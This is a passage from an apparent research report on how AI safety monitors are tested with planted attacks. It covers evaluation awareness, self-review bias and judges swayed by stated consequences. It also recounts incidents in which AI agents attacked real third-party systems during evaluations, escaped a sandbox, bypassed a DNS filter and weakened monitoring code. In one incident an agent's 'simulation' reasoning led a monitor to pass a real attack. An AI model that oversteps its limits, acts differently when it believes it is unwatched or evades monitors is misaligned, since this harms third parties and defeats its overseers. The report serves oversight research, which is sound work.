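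Averages can also hide a change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a newer Mistral model was slightly more lenient on average when it scored research proposals. But 93% of its scores were a single value, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that companies that supply models can change or retire them without notice, so operators may not know that an update has happened. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge on about 200 calls with fixed, known examples before it scores anything important. For a monitor, these would be known-answer tests, and they should include borderline transcripts. If a new model lowers every suspicion score by two points out of ten, a blatant attack will still trigger an alert, but a transcript that used to score just above the threshold will not.

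Operators can check whether their drift chart would show a change in the judge by deliberately making one. *Who Drifted* (2026) studied how to tell such a change from a change in the system being judged. It changed the judge in two ways, by replacing it with a smaller model and by giving the original model a stricter prompt.

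## Experiments on whether language models can tell a test from real use

A monitor can overfit to constructed violations even if it has no concept of a test. General language models do have that concept, because their training data includes a lot of writing about AI evaluations. Companies increasingly use these models as monitors, adding little more than an instruction. Nearly all research on evaluation awareness is about models that are answering questions or carrying out tasks, so it applies only indirectly to monitors.

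### Sorting test transcripts from real ones

In the first systematic measurement, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best AUROC, which measures how well a model's ratings separate tests from real use, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The agent figure is more worrying because AI monitors read agent transcripts.

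Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with twelve models, more recent evaluations and more varied records of real use. They used 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, including coding sessions that developers published. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions, such as whether someone will use the output or only score it. The model's rating of the transcript is the share of its answers that point to an evaluation.

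The AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The mix of transcripts in the collection may explain part of these scores. Chats make up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60.

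An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the test and real transcripts. If planted violations differed this much from real ones, the bound would allow a gap of 53 points between planted and real recall. Planted and real violations may well differ less, because many of the evaluation transcripts are short questions and answers that hardly resemble an agent's usual work.

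The same ability would do little to help a monitor let real violations pass. Suppose, as before, that there are 100 planted violations for every real one, and that the monitor's ratings of the two follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.89, a monitor that ignored only violations at least as likely to be real as planted would ignore about 4% of the real ones. A monitor could still overfit to a cue, though.

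### What gives a transcript away

One cue was which model had written the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models rate real coding sessions from all six on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (test). Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use, and they scored 0.155 lower than the other models' sessions. The model that wrote a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, even though all the sessions were real. The researchers traced this mainly to the models' style rather than to the tasks people had given them.

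When operators write seeded attacks with one model and monitor agents that run on another, the monitor could respond to the difference in style between the two models, even if the violation were perfectly convincing.

The wording of the question also strongly affected the answers. GPT-5.4 was shown transcripts from SWE-bench Mini and GDPval, which are evaluations built from realistic work tasks. It nearly always chose a practical purpose over a wish to measure performance when asked about the motive behind the interactions, but usually identified the same transcripts as tests when asked where they came from. These results make it hard to say whether GPT-5.4 "knows" that such a transcript is a test, and a monitor's prompt contains neither question.

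Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise it unprompted. But the scores depend on which questions the model is asked. Needham and colleagues had used the same five for every model, and choosing questions for each model separately raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. The scores also depend on models answering honestly, which nobody has checked.

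### Models that mention the test

Models sometimes say, without being prompted, that they might be in a test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, describes an early example in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. In perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, a model wrote something like "this could be a test to see whether I'll deviate from my core goal".

Later rates were much higher. Li and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs testing it for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 20% to 80% during training.

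Safety training can also increase a model's awareness that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, to consult written rules against scheming before they act. OpenAI reports that covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but cautions that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. Hobbhahn says that some of this training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that it rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3.

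If those rates come from comparable tests, o3 voiced awareness of being tested far too rarely for that to explain most of the fall in covert actions. The main worry is awareness that a model doesn't express. Training for capability alone can also lead a model to reason about being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported in 2026 that "metagaming", or reasoning about the test instead of the task, emerged in o3 without any safety training. An operator who upgrades a monitor to a newer model could therefore get more evaluation awareness along with better judgement.

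Counting a model's remarks about tests is a crude way to measure whether it suspects one. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online guide to Anthropic's findings, the company attributes the increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them. A lack of remarks is also weak evidence. For a set of case studies, Anthropic chose mainly transcripts in which the model didn't mention an evaluation, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to show that the model hadn't suspected one.

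### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

Researchers can look for unspoken awareness with an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six open models from four families. In every model, the probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Information that distinguishes the two is therefore present in the models, but the models may not use it. Test prompts may also differ from real ones in topic or length, and a probe can detect such differences even if the model has no concept of a test.

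Anthropic has a tool that uses one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in readable text. The blog post *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (Robo Rhythms, 2026) reports that the tool found a belief that an evaluation was under way on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but less than 1% of the time in sessions with users who had agreed to share their data.

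The figures fall well short of supporting Robo Rhythms' conclusion that Claude has a "test mode" and a "production mode". On 74% of the problems, the tool found no sign that Claude believed it was being tested, and a model-written description can be wrong. The benchmark is also famous, and a company's private seeded attacks might be harder to recognise. Still, the difference between 26% and under 1% would matter if it also affected a monitor's verdicts.

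The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of Anthropic's tests. Researchers then suppressed a pattern of activity associated with being in a test. The model mentioned a test in between zero and 40% of runs, down from about 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose to between 1% and 9%, according to Longterm Wiki. The model had apparently behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

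Suppressing a pattern can also disturb other parts of a model's behaviour, so some of that rise may have another cause. But Li and colleagues cite two other research teams that changed models' safety-relevant behaviour with similar methods. OpenAI also accepts that evaluation awareness has already affected alignment evaluation results.

### Evaluations built from real conversations

One response is to build evaluations from real conversations. In 2025, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations, removed the assistant's last reply from each and had a different model write a new one. According to Longterm Wiki, evaluation awareness was "far lower" than in ordinary pre-release tests.

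OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulated deployment is better than traditional evaluations at estimating how often a new model will misbehave, partly because it covers more of the ways people use the model. It adds that traditional evaluations are still crucial for behaviour that is very rare in ordinary traffic.

Serious violations by agents fall in that rare category, which limits how useful this method is for monitors. Operators can start from a real transcript, but someone has to add the violation, which may stand out from the rest. Rewriting more of the transcript doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and the original writer's identity still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in ratings.

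However, Ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, points out that it would be acceptable for a model to suspect a test everywhere, even in real use, as long as it couldn't tell tests from real use. The same is true of monitors, because suspicion that is equally common in planted and real violations creates no gap between measured and real recall.

### Monitors that review their own model's work

A monitor may also judge an action differently depending on who took it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as changing code and forwarding confidential emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the second format, the action appeared as the model's own earlier output. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it in the same reply.

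In the experiment on code, GPT-5 separated its own working patches from its failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 rated it in the same reply, mostly because GPT-5 gave higher ratings to patches that didn't work. In another experiment, these self-review formats made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch in which the model had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

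Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help. Khullar and colleagues doubt that the models were deliberately covering for themselves. They compare the effect to people's tendency to defend decisions they have already made.

Planted tests can miss this effect because someone other than the monitor usually writes them. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-review formats, its AUROC was still 0.99. An operator who checked a self-reviewing monitor with a fixed set of other people's code would therefore have expected near-perfect results, but the monitor's AUROC on its own work was 0.89 to 0.92. This fits the definition of test recognition used here, because the planted cases carry a cue (another author) that the real ones lack. The effect can occur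 without the monitor suspecting a test and without any selection process producing it.

Khullar and colleagues recommend a fairly easy remedy, which is to give the monitor the transcript in a new conversation. Offline monitors normally work this way. The problem is more pressing for coding agents that check their own changes before submitting them, a setup developers may choose to save money.

The bias may not extend to a monitor that is only related to the agent. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when a model rated its own actions, and much weaker or absent when the model rated another model's. They cite earlier research in which GPT-4 recognised its own writing and tended to prefer it, and a 2025 study by Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues that found a similar preference for the output of related models. That preference could have other causes, such as the related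 model's answers being better, and it is weak evidence about whether a monitor will excuse a violation. Anthropic's few tests of a model monitoring another instance of itself were probably too unrealistic to settle that question.

### Judges that know the consequences

Planted tests could also mislead operators if a monitor changed its verdicts according to what was at stake. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same 1,520 responses and changed only the system prompt, the standing instruction a judge receives first. The neutral version described the judge as a helpful assistant. The others added that low scores would cause the evaluated model to be retrained, that low scores would cause it to be permanently shut down, or that high scores would cause it to be released to millions of users.

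The clearest effects were on subtly harmful answers to prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table gives the share of these answers that each judge called unsafe:

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

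All three judges became more lenient in every case. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of release to make them stricter, since a mistake would then reach millions of people, but it produced the largest drop in strictness. A deliberate attempt to protect the other model is therefore an unlikely explanation. The judges may instead become less likely to give an "unsafe" verdict whenever the prompt stresses how important the evaluation is.

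The effect is also smaller and less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two sets of safety prompts, but the drops in their detailed results average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. On the second set, Qwen2.5-72B called slightly more of the subtly harmful answers unsafe when the prompt mentioned shutdown or release. On HarmBench, it also called fewer perfectly safe answers unsafe (7.3% instead of 10%), so part of the drop in detection seems to come from a higher threshold for flagging.

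The paper's other main claim is that this bias is not visible in a judge's reasoning. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 judgments. The search may not have worked, because the keywords included "consequence" and "production", and it would be surprising if neither word appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful advice. A known-answer test, running the search on a few passages that contained the keywords, would have shown whether it worked.

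Operators can avoid the most obvious version of this problem by using the same prompt for planted and live cases. If the prompt includes "this is a calibration exercise" during tests but "flagged agents will be shut down" in normal use, the tests don't measure how the monitor behaves with the prompt it receives in deployment.

### No direct test of monitors

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a monitor recognises planted violations and treats them differently from real ones. EvalDetectBench, by Li and colleagues, comes closest. It includes some real sessions in which agents deleted data or acted without permission, trimmed around the misbehaviour. But the models only had to say whether a transcript came from a test, not judge the agent's conduct, so the results can't show whether recognising a test affects what a model flags.

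Storf and colleagues had realism ratings for their synthetic transcripts but didn't report whether monitors judged the less realistic ones differently. Khullar and colleagues linked a cue to changes in verdicts, but the cue was authorship. The experiments that suppressed awareness of tests did so in models acting as agents. Nobody seems to have done this to a monitor and checked whether its verdicts on seeded attacks changed.

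Language models can often tell test transcripts from real ones when asked, and suspecting a test can change how they behave as agents. No one has measured whether a monitor forms that suspicion while looking for misconduct, or whether the suspicion affects its verdict.

### A monitor could flag staged cases or dismiss them

If recognizing a test does affect a monitor's verdicts, it could raise or lower the monitor's score. A monitor that takes a transcript for an exercise may flag it to pass the test, or it may report nothing because no real data was stolen or system damaged. Li and colleagues describe the same two possibilities for agents, which may behave well because someone is testing them, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

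The model of test recognition introduced earlier assumed that the monitor flags every test it recognises. If it flags only a share a of them, its measured recall becomes

M = qa + (1 − q)r,

where q is again the share of tests recognised and r is real recall. The gap between measured and real recall is q(a − r). Suppose real recall is 80% and the monitor recognises half of its tests. If it flags all of those, it scores 90%. If it dismisses most of them and flags only 20%, it scores 50%. And if it happens to flag 80%, it scores exactly 80%, so the operators get the right answer even though the monitor may be deciding half of the cases for the wrong reasons.

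A score that is too low is a safer error than one that is too high, because it leads operators to investigate, but it can also lead them to fix the wrong thing. Suppose a monitor with a real recall of 80% recognises 20% of its tests and flags only one in five of those, which gives a score of 68%. A newer model with the same real recall then replaces it, but recognises half of the tests, so the score falls to 50%. The operators see what looks like severe drift, try several new prompts, and keep one that makes the monitor flag anything that looks staged. The score rises to 90%, but recall on real violations is still 80%.

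## What AI companies have reported about their own monitors

The experiments described so far used staged violations. AI companies also have records of a few unstaged ones, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported how their monitors performed on some of them. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about offline monitoring of its internal agents. Outsiders can check little of what these two companies report because the monitors and nearly all the transcripts are private.

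### Real attacks replayed through Anthropic's monitors

In 2026 several of Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluations as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice machine to find secret text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

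In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the events as a simulation. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real.

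Anthropic later ran several monitors over these three transcripts to see which would have caught the attacks. One was part of the offline monitoring it uses on internal work, in which a prompted Opus 4.8 model screens the transcript before a second-stage filter. Another was the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, its coding product. The classifier checks each action before it runs and can block it.

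| Model that attacked | Offline monitor | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident | would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | would have flagged the incident | would have blocked 7% |

Anthropic then removed Mythos 5's reasoning and gave the offline monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. For the same actions, the share flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. According to Anthropic, the reasoning had led the monitor to classify the activity as simulated and therefore permitted.

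The monitor treated a real attack as staged and let it pass, which is close to the reverse of test recognition. This suggests that a monitor could also dismiss a seeded attack that looked staged. But this is only one transcript, and the monitor got the idea that the attack was staged from the agent's own account instead of working it out from the evidence.

The research model's transcript shows why operators can't simply hide the reasoning from their monitors. The offline monitor flagged nothing in the user's messages, tool calls or tool results, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to infer from the rest of the transcript. Operators could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and accept a flag from either run. That would have caught all three incidents, but with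 more false alarms and about twice the computing.

The auto-mode classifier had trouble with a different incident, in which it would have blocked few of the research model's actions, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which it is instructed not to block. A low rate per action is worse for a blocking monitor than for an offline one, because every action a blocking monitor lets through takes effect, while an offline monitor may need only one good flag for a person to review the transcript. The rates in the table therefore can't be compared directly with the share of seeded attacks that a monitor flags, which usually counts whole transcripts or samples.

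Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which screen for misuse by customers, would have stopped all three sessions. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would presumably have stopped a harmless run of the same exercise too. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many before the model reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much.

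The company also reports that its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. It built them to detect sandbox escapes, apparently after the incidents, so their success is weaker evidence about future attacks than the offline monitor's failure is.

### Seeded attacks in which the agent excuses itself

In Anthropic's earlier tests, a monitor had flagged most of the samples in which a model played a misaligned persona. A model playing such a persona is likely to reveal its bad intentions in its reasoning, whereas Mythos 5's reasoning contained an excuse. A monitor that relies heavily on stated intentions could catch most of the misaligned personas and still miss an agent that justifies its actions as harmless.

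Operators could test for this by taking seeded attacks that the monitor already flags and rewriting only the agent's reasoning. In one version the agent would insist that the target was simulated, and in another that it had permission, which was Opus 4.7's excuse. If the verdict changed, they would know that the excuse was responsible. Anthropic ran the reverse of this test when it removed Mythos 5's reasoning. It now says that when a monitor reads an agent's reasoning, it is crucial to red-team the monitor against biased reasoning, its term for reading evidence in whatever way justifies an action.

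Anthropic has also sorted examples of biased reasoning from Mythos 5's training, which could give operators more excuses to plant in their tests. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the excuse was that the tests would not check for what the model was doing. Another 12.7% involved a loophole in the rules. The claim "this isn't real", which misled the monitor in the PyPI incident, accounted for only 0.5%. A set of 100 tests drawn at random from this mixture would have about a 61% chance of containing no example of that claim, so it would be a poor guide to whether the monitor can still be misled by it.

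The right verdict on a staged attack can also be hard to decide. When operators stage an attack in a sandbox, an agent that calls it a simulation is correct, and so is a monitor that agrees. Anthropic had this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario to test its models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. Anthropic admits that messages in the scenario may have given it away, because a language model played the humans. In monitor tests, it seems sensible to count a flag as the correct verdict on such conduct, whatever the agent says about its surroundings.

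People can accept an agent's excuse too. In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, including that a letter to Congress blamed the misconfiguration more than the models' goals and that Anthropic later walked this back. Rewritten seeded attacks should therefore reach the human reviewers, because the case summaries they read may contain the same excuse.

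Later experiments gave Anthropic better evidence than the agent's own account. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without the preceding context were much more likely than the original to read the output as a sign of a real system. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the signs of a real system clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be doing real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

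Anthropic plans to make the offline monitor more robust to biased reasoning. Meanwhile, it runs an extra classifier on internal use, with instructions aimed at incidents like these. This is sensible, but the three transcripts now influence which changes Anthropic makes to its monitoring, so passing them in future will be weaker evidence than failing one was this time. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. Other companies can now run it through their own monitors, and should probably do so soon, because later models may have been trained on the transcript and Anthropic's analysis of it.

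### A search of 481 million transcripts

The fourth known incident dates from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after accidentally making its own target unreachable. Anthropic did not find the incident until August. Its first search, done with help from an AI agent, had covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, but it missed a set in which a model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set while assembling material for METR. Before Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, Rep. Casar's office had asked whether the company could affirm that the first three were the only ones.

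A seeded attack among the 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed this fault, because the fourth incident was never in that group. Anthropic would have had to plant the attack in the original logs before anyone decided which logs to scan.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts from its red team, non-cyber evaluations, training environments and sub-agents. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

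The four incidents serve as a small known-answer test of the search. Finding all four shows only that recall is above about 47%, at 95% confidence, because a search with 47% recall would still find all four about one time in twenty. At that recall, the search would miss a single further incident 53% of the time, and if there were four more, it would miss all of them about 8% of the time. Searching 481 million transcripts greatly improves coverage, but it doesn't make the recall estimate more precise, because that depends on how many known violations were among them.

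Even the 47% figure holds only if the four incidents are independent examples of whatever else might be hidden in the transcripts. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner and involved unintended internet access, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. If an agent had sabotaged code inside the company's own systems and no public address had appeared in the transcript, the first stage would have discarded that transcript before Claude reviewed it.

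Anthropic could get a better estimate by hiding more known cases in the logs. In the rebuilt scenario, 82% of Mythos 5 runs turned harmful, which amounts to about 123 transcripts. If a search found all of them, the same calculation would support a recall of at least 97.6%. But these transcripts are variations on one scenario and far from independent, so operators would also need other kinds of seeded attacks, preferably designed by people who had not designed the search.

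### Coverage of Anthropic's internal work

Anthropic has extended its monitoring during 2026. Its February risk report described automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code use, and monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes offline monitoring during training and evaluations, and classifiers that block actions in internal deployments. Wider coverage can catch violations that better recall on the old traffic would not. Even a perfect monitor of employees' coding sessions would have missed the four incidents above, because they happened in evaluations.

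According to ai.rud.is, a monitor based on Opus 4.6 reads every extended-thinking completion from Anthropic's common agent setups. The monitor is "completion-only", which presumably means it reads only what the model writes, not the rest of the transcript. If so, a mistaken excuse may be especially likely to mislead it, because the evidence against the excuse is often in the tool results.

The fuller monitor reads more of each case but samples as little as 0.2% of one broad class of traffic. At that rate, about 350 transcripts would have to contain violations for the monitor to have an even chance of reading at least one of them. Such sampling could catch misbehavior that an agent repeats thousands of times, but it offers almost no protection against a single serious act, however well the monitor scores on seeded attacks.

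Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. If training penalised a model whenever a monitor flagged it, the model could learn to avoid flags while still misbehaving. The monitor's recall would then fall, and old seeded attacks would not reveal the drop. Anthropic has resumed most of this training, but some environments remain paused until they get a manual review or an updated classifier.

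### METR's assessments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results of a pilot exercise that assessed the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The staff member who attacked Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR adds that the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the staff member's notes and brainstorming. It concludes that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, presumably because the models would have to plan in reasoning that a monitor can read.

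METR counts on a model's reasoning to expose an attack. That is a good argument about a model that sets out to evade its monitors, but it applies less well to Mythos 5. Its reasoning misled the offline monitor by making the attack look harmless, apparently without any plan to do so. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents, so the reasoning contained no plotting for the monitor to detect.

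METR also reviewed the August risk report in October 2026. According to thezvi, it questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These positions are compatible because monitoring is only part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It claims that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment, but says they are only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from hidden misalignment across most situations. A monitor with poor recall would weaken the claims about safeguards but might not affect the others.

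Anthropic acknowledges in the report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would affect the other claims too. It raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the UK AI Security Institute's test in which an agent attacked an open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised the rating while acknowledging that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low".

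### Employees' reports and random checks at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every case of misconduct that its employees had reported. It also said that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic. These cases were real, so unlike seeded attacks, they did not depend on someone imagining what an agent might do. GovAI objects that we learn little from the result if employees notice only the obvious cases.

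For example, agents might commit 100 violations, of which 20 are blatant. If employees report only those 20 and the monitor flags only the same 20, it has caught every reported case, but its recall is 20%. Capture-recapture has the same problem when two inspectors find the same things easy to spot. Employee reports would be a more useful check if employees closely read a random sample of transcripts, because they might then find violations that did not stand out.

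OpenAI described something closer to this in October 2026. Its monitoring system now has several layers and sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic for review. Each violation found in that sample represents about 20 in all unflagged traffic. For example, if the monitor catches 40 real violations in a month and the review finds three more, the monitor has missed about 60 and its recall is about 40%. This check needs no planted tests, so there is no cue for a monitor to recognise.

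The weakness of random checks is that serious violations are rare. If a monitor missed two in a year, there would be about a 90% chance that neither was in the sample. If reviewers found no violations in the sample, OpenAI could say with 95% confidence that the monitor had missed at most 58, assuming the reviewers recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to 118. Random checks can show that a monitor is missing a common kind of misconduct, but OpenAI still needs planted tests for the rare kinds. Planting some among the unflagged 5% that reviewers check would also measure how well they recognise violations.

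### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped from an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. This test showed that the monitoring can detect at least one real attack. It also measured the delay, which matters because a late alert may not prevent the damage.

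The replay is weak evidence about how well the monitor would catch new incidents. One success in one trial supports only a recall above 5%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's engineers also knew in detail what the agents had done, and would naturally have wanted the improved monitoring to catch the same behavior again. Even without deliberately copying any feature of the incident, they could have made a successful result more likely by trying several designs and keeping those that gave an early alert on the replay.

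The next attack may also differ in the details that triggered the alert. A monitor could respond to a large group of agents exchanging messages but miss a single agent that works quietly for a day. OpenAI could learn more by asking people who had not worked on the new system to write variations of the attack, with fewer agents or another way out of the evaluation. It could also replay incidents from other companies. Anthropic has built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack to test its own models. None of the production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit loopholes did so in 38% of runs. Transcripts of those runs would make reasonable seeded attacks for a monitor.

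A replay of an old transcript can't show how agents would react to the alert, either. Operators can find out by restarting the agents after the alert. In its test of the auto-mode classifier, Anthropic let Mythos 5 continue from the point where the classifier would have blocked it. The model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

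### Wrong severity and weakened monitoring code

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates web addresses into machines' numeric addresses. OpenAI's monitors reportedly did not flag all the related events at the expected severity. An event marked as minor may wait in a queue, while someone would look at an urgent one immediately. A simple count of flags would not show this delay and would make the result look like a success.

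Recall should therefore count only flags rated severe enough to trigger the intended response. A planted test for this fault would have an expected severity as well as an expected verdict. Operators could stage a bypass of the DNS filter, split into several events as a real one would be, and check the severity rating of each event. They should also include some minor breaches to detect a monitor that rates everything as urgent.

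In two cases from October 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring in code they were editing. According to a press account, one agent reversed a test for whether the monitor was present. OpenAI clarified that these were not the monitors watching those agents, so the cases are poor evidence that the agents were trying to escape their own supervision. The changes could still have left other agents unmonitored if the code had gone into use.

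Known-answer tests sent straight to the monitor would not have exposed the reversed check, because the monitor would have given the right verdicts. If the check is meant to let an agent start only when a monitor is attached, engineers could try to start one harmless agent with a monitor and one without, and confirm that only the first starts. A seeded attack inserted at the start of the pipeline would be a good second test.

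The right test for the other case depends on what the agent weakened. If it had changed the monitor's prompt or alarm threshold, rerunning a set of known-answer tests before accepting the edit could show which verdicts had changed, as long as some tests were borderline. If it had hidden some traffic from the monitor, those tests would all pass, and operators would need to seed an attack in that traffic.

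A person or a model also reviews the code that agents write. Testers could check either kind of reviewer with a honeypot violation, submitting a useful code change that also quietly weakens monitoring and seeing whether the reviewer objects. A reviewer who catches the deletion of a whole monitor could still miss a reversed condition, which can be a one-word change and may easily pass as a mistake or a cleanup.

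### GovAI's five recommendations

GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either company's offline monitoring from what had been public when it wrote, which was before the August risk report. Anthropic's flag rates, for instance, stop short of human review. GovAI asks companies to:

1. report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
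2. report the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they stand for.

Multiplying the first three would give a rough estimate of the chance that an attack in a given type of traffic leads someone to act. The companies have since published some of these figures. For example, Anthropic's August report includes sampling rates. But its analysis of the real incidents mostly gives the share of actions flagged and omits how many of those flags would have reached a human reviewer.

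The figures on delay are harder to use because they measure different things. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. OpenAI's figure of about 30 minutes is how long a rebuilt system took to give an alert in a replay of an attack that its builders already knew about. A company that reports a delay should say whether it measured a real discovery or a replay, and how long a person took to respond to the alert.

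The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check from outside. Anthropic's results suggest a partial test, because the company can now compare a few real incidents with its synthetic ones. If a monitor flags nearly every synthetic attack but misses one of three real incidents, the synthetic attacks may be too easy. Three incidents are thin evidence, but the Mythos 5 transcript also shows in what way the synthetic attacks were too easy, which a detection rate alone could not show.

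GovAI's list leaves out false alarms, and a company could improve its second figure simply by sending more of everything to human review. The list also doesn't cover whether the company had already used the synthetic attacks to choose or tune the monitor. A company could follow all five recommendations using realistic attacks that its engineers had worked on for a year, and the resulting detection rate would be little guide to how well the monitor would detect an attack they had never seen.

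## Ways to keep tests unrecognised and to check that they are

Making seeded attacks realistic, as GovAI recommends, removes some of the cues that mark them as planted. Operators also need to limit how much test results shape the monitor and to check whether it has begun to recognise its tests. Some of these checks should use no planted inputs.

### Building tests from real sessions

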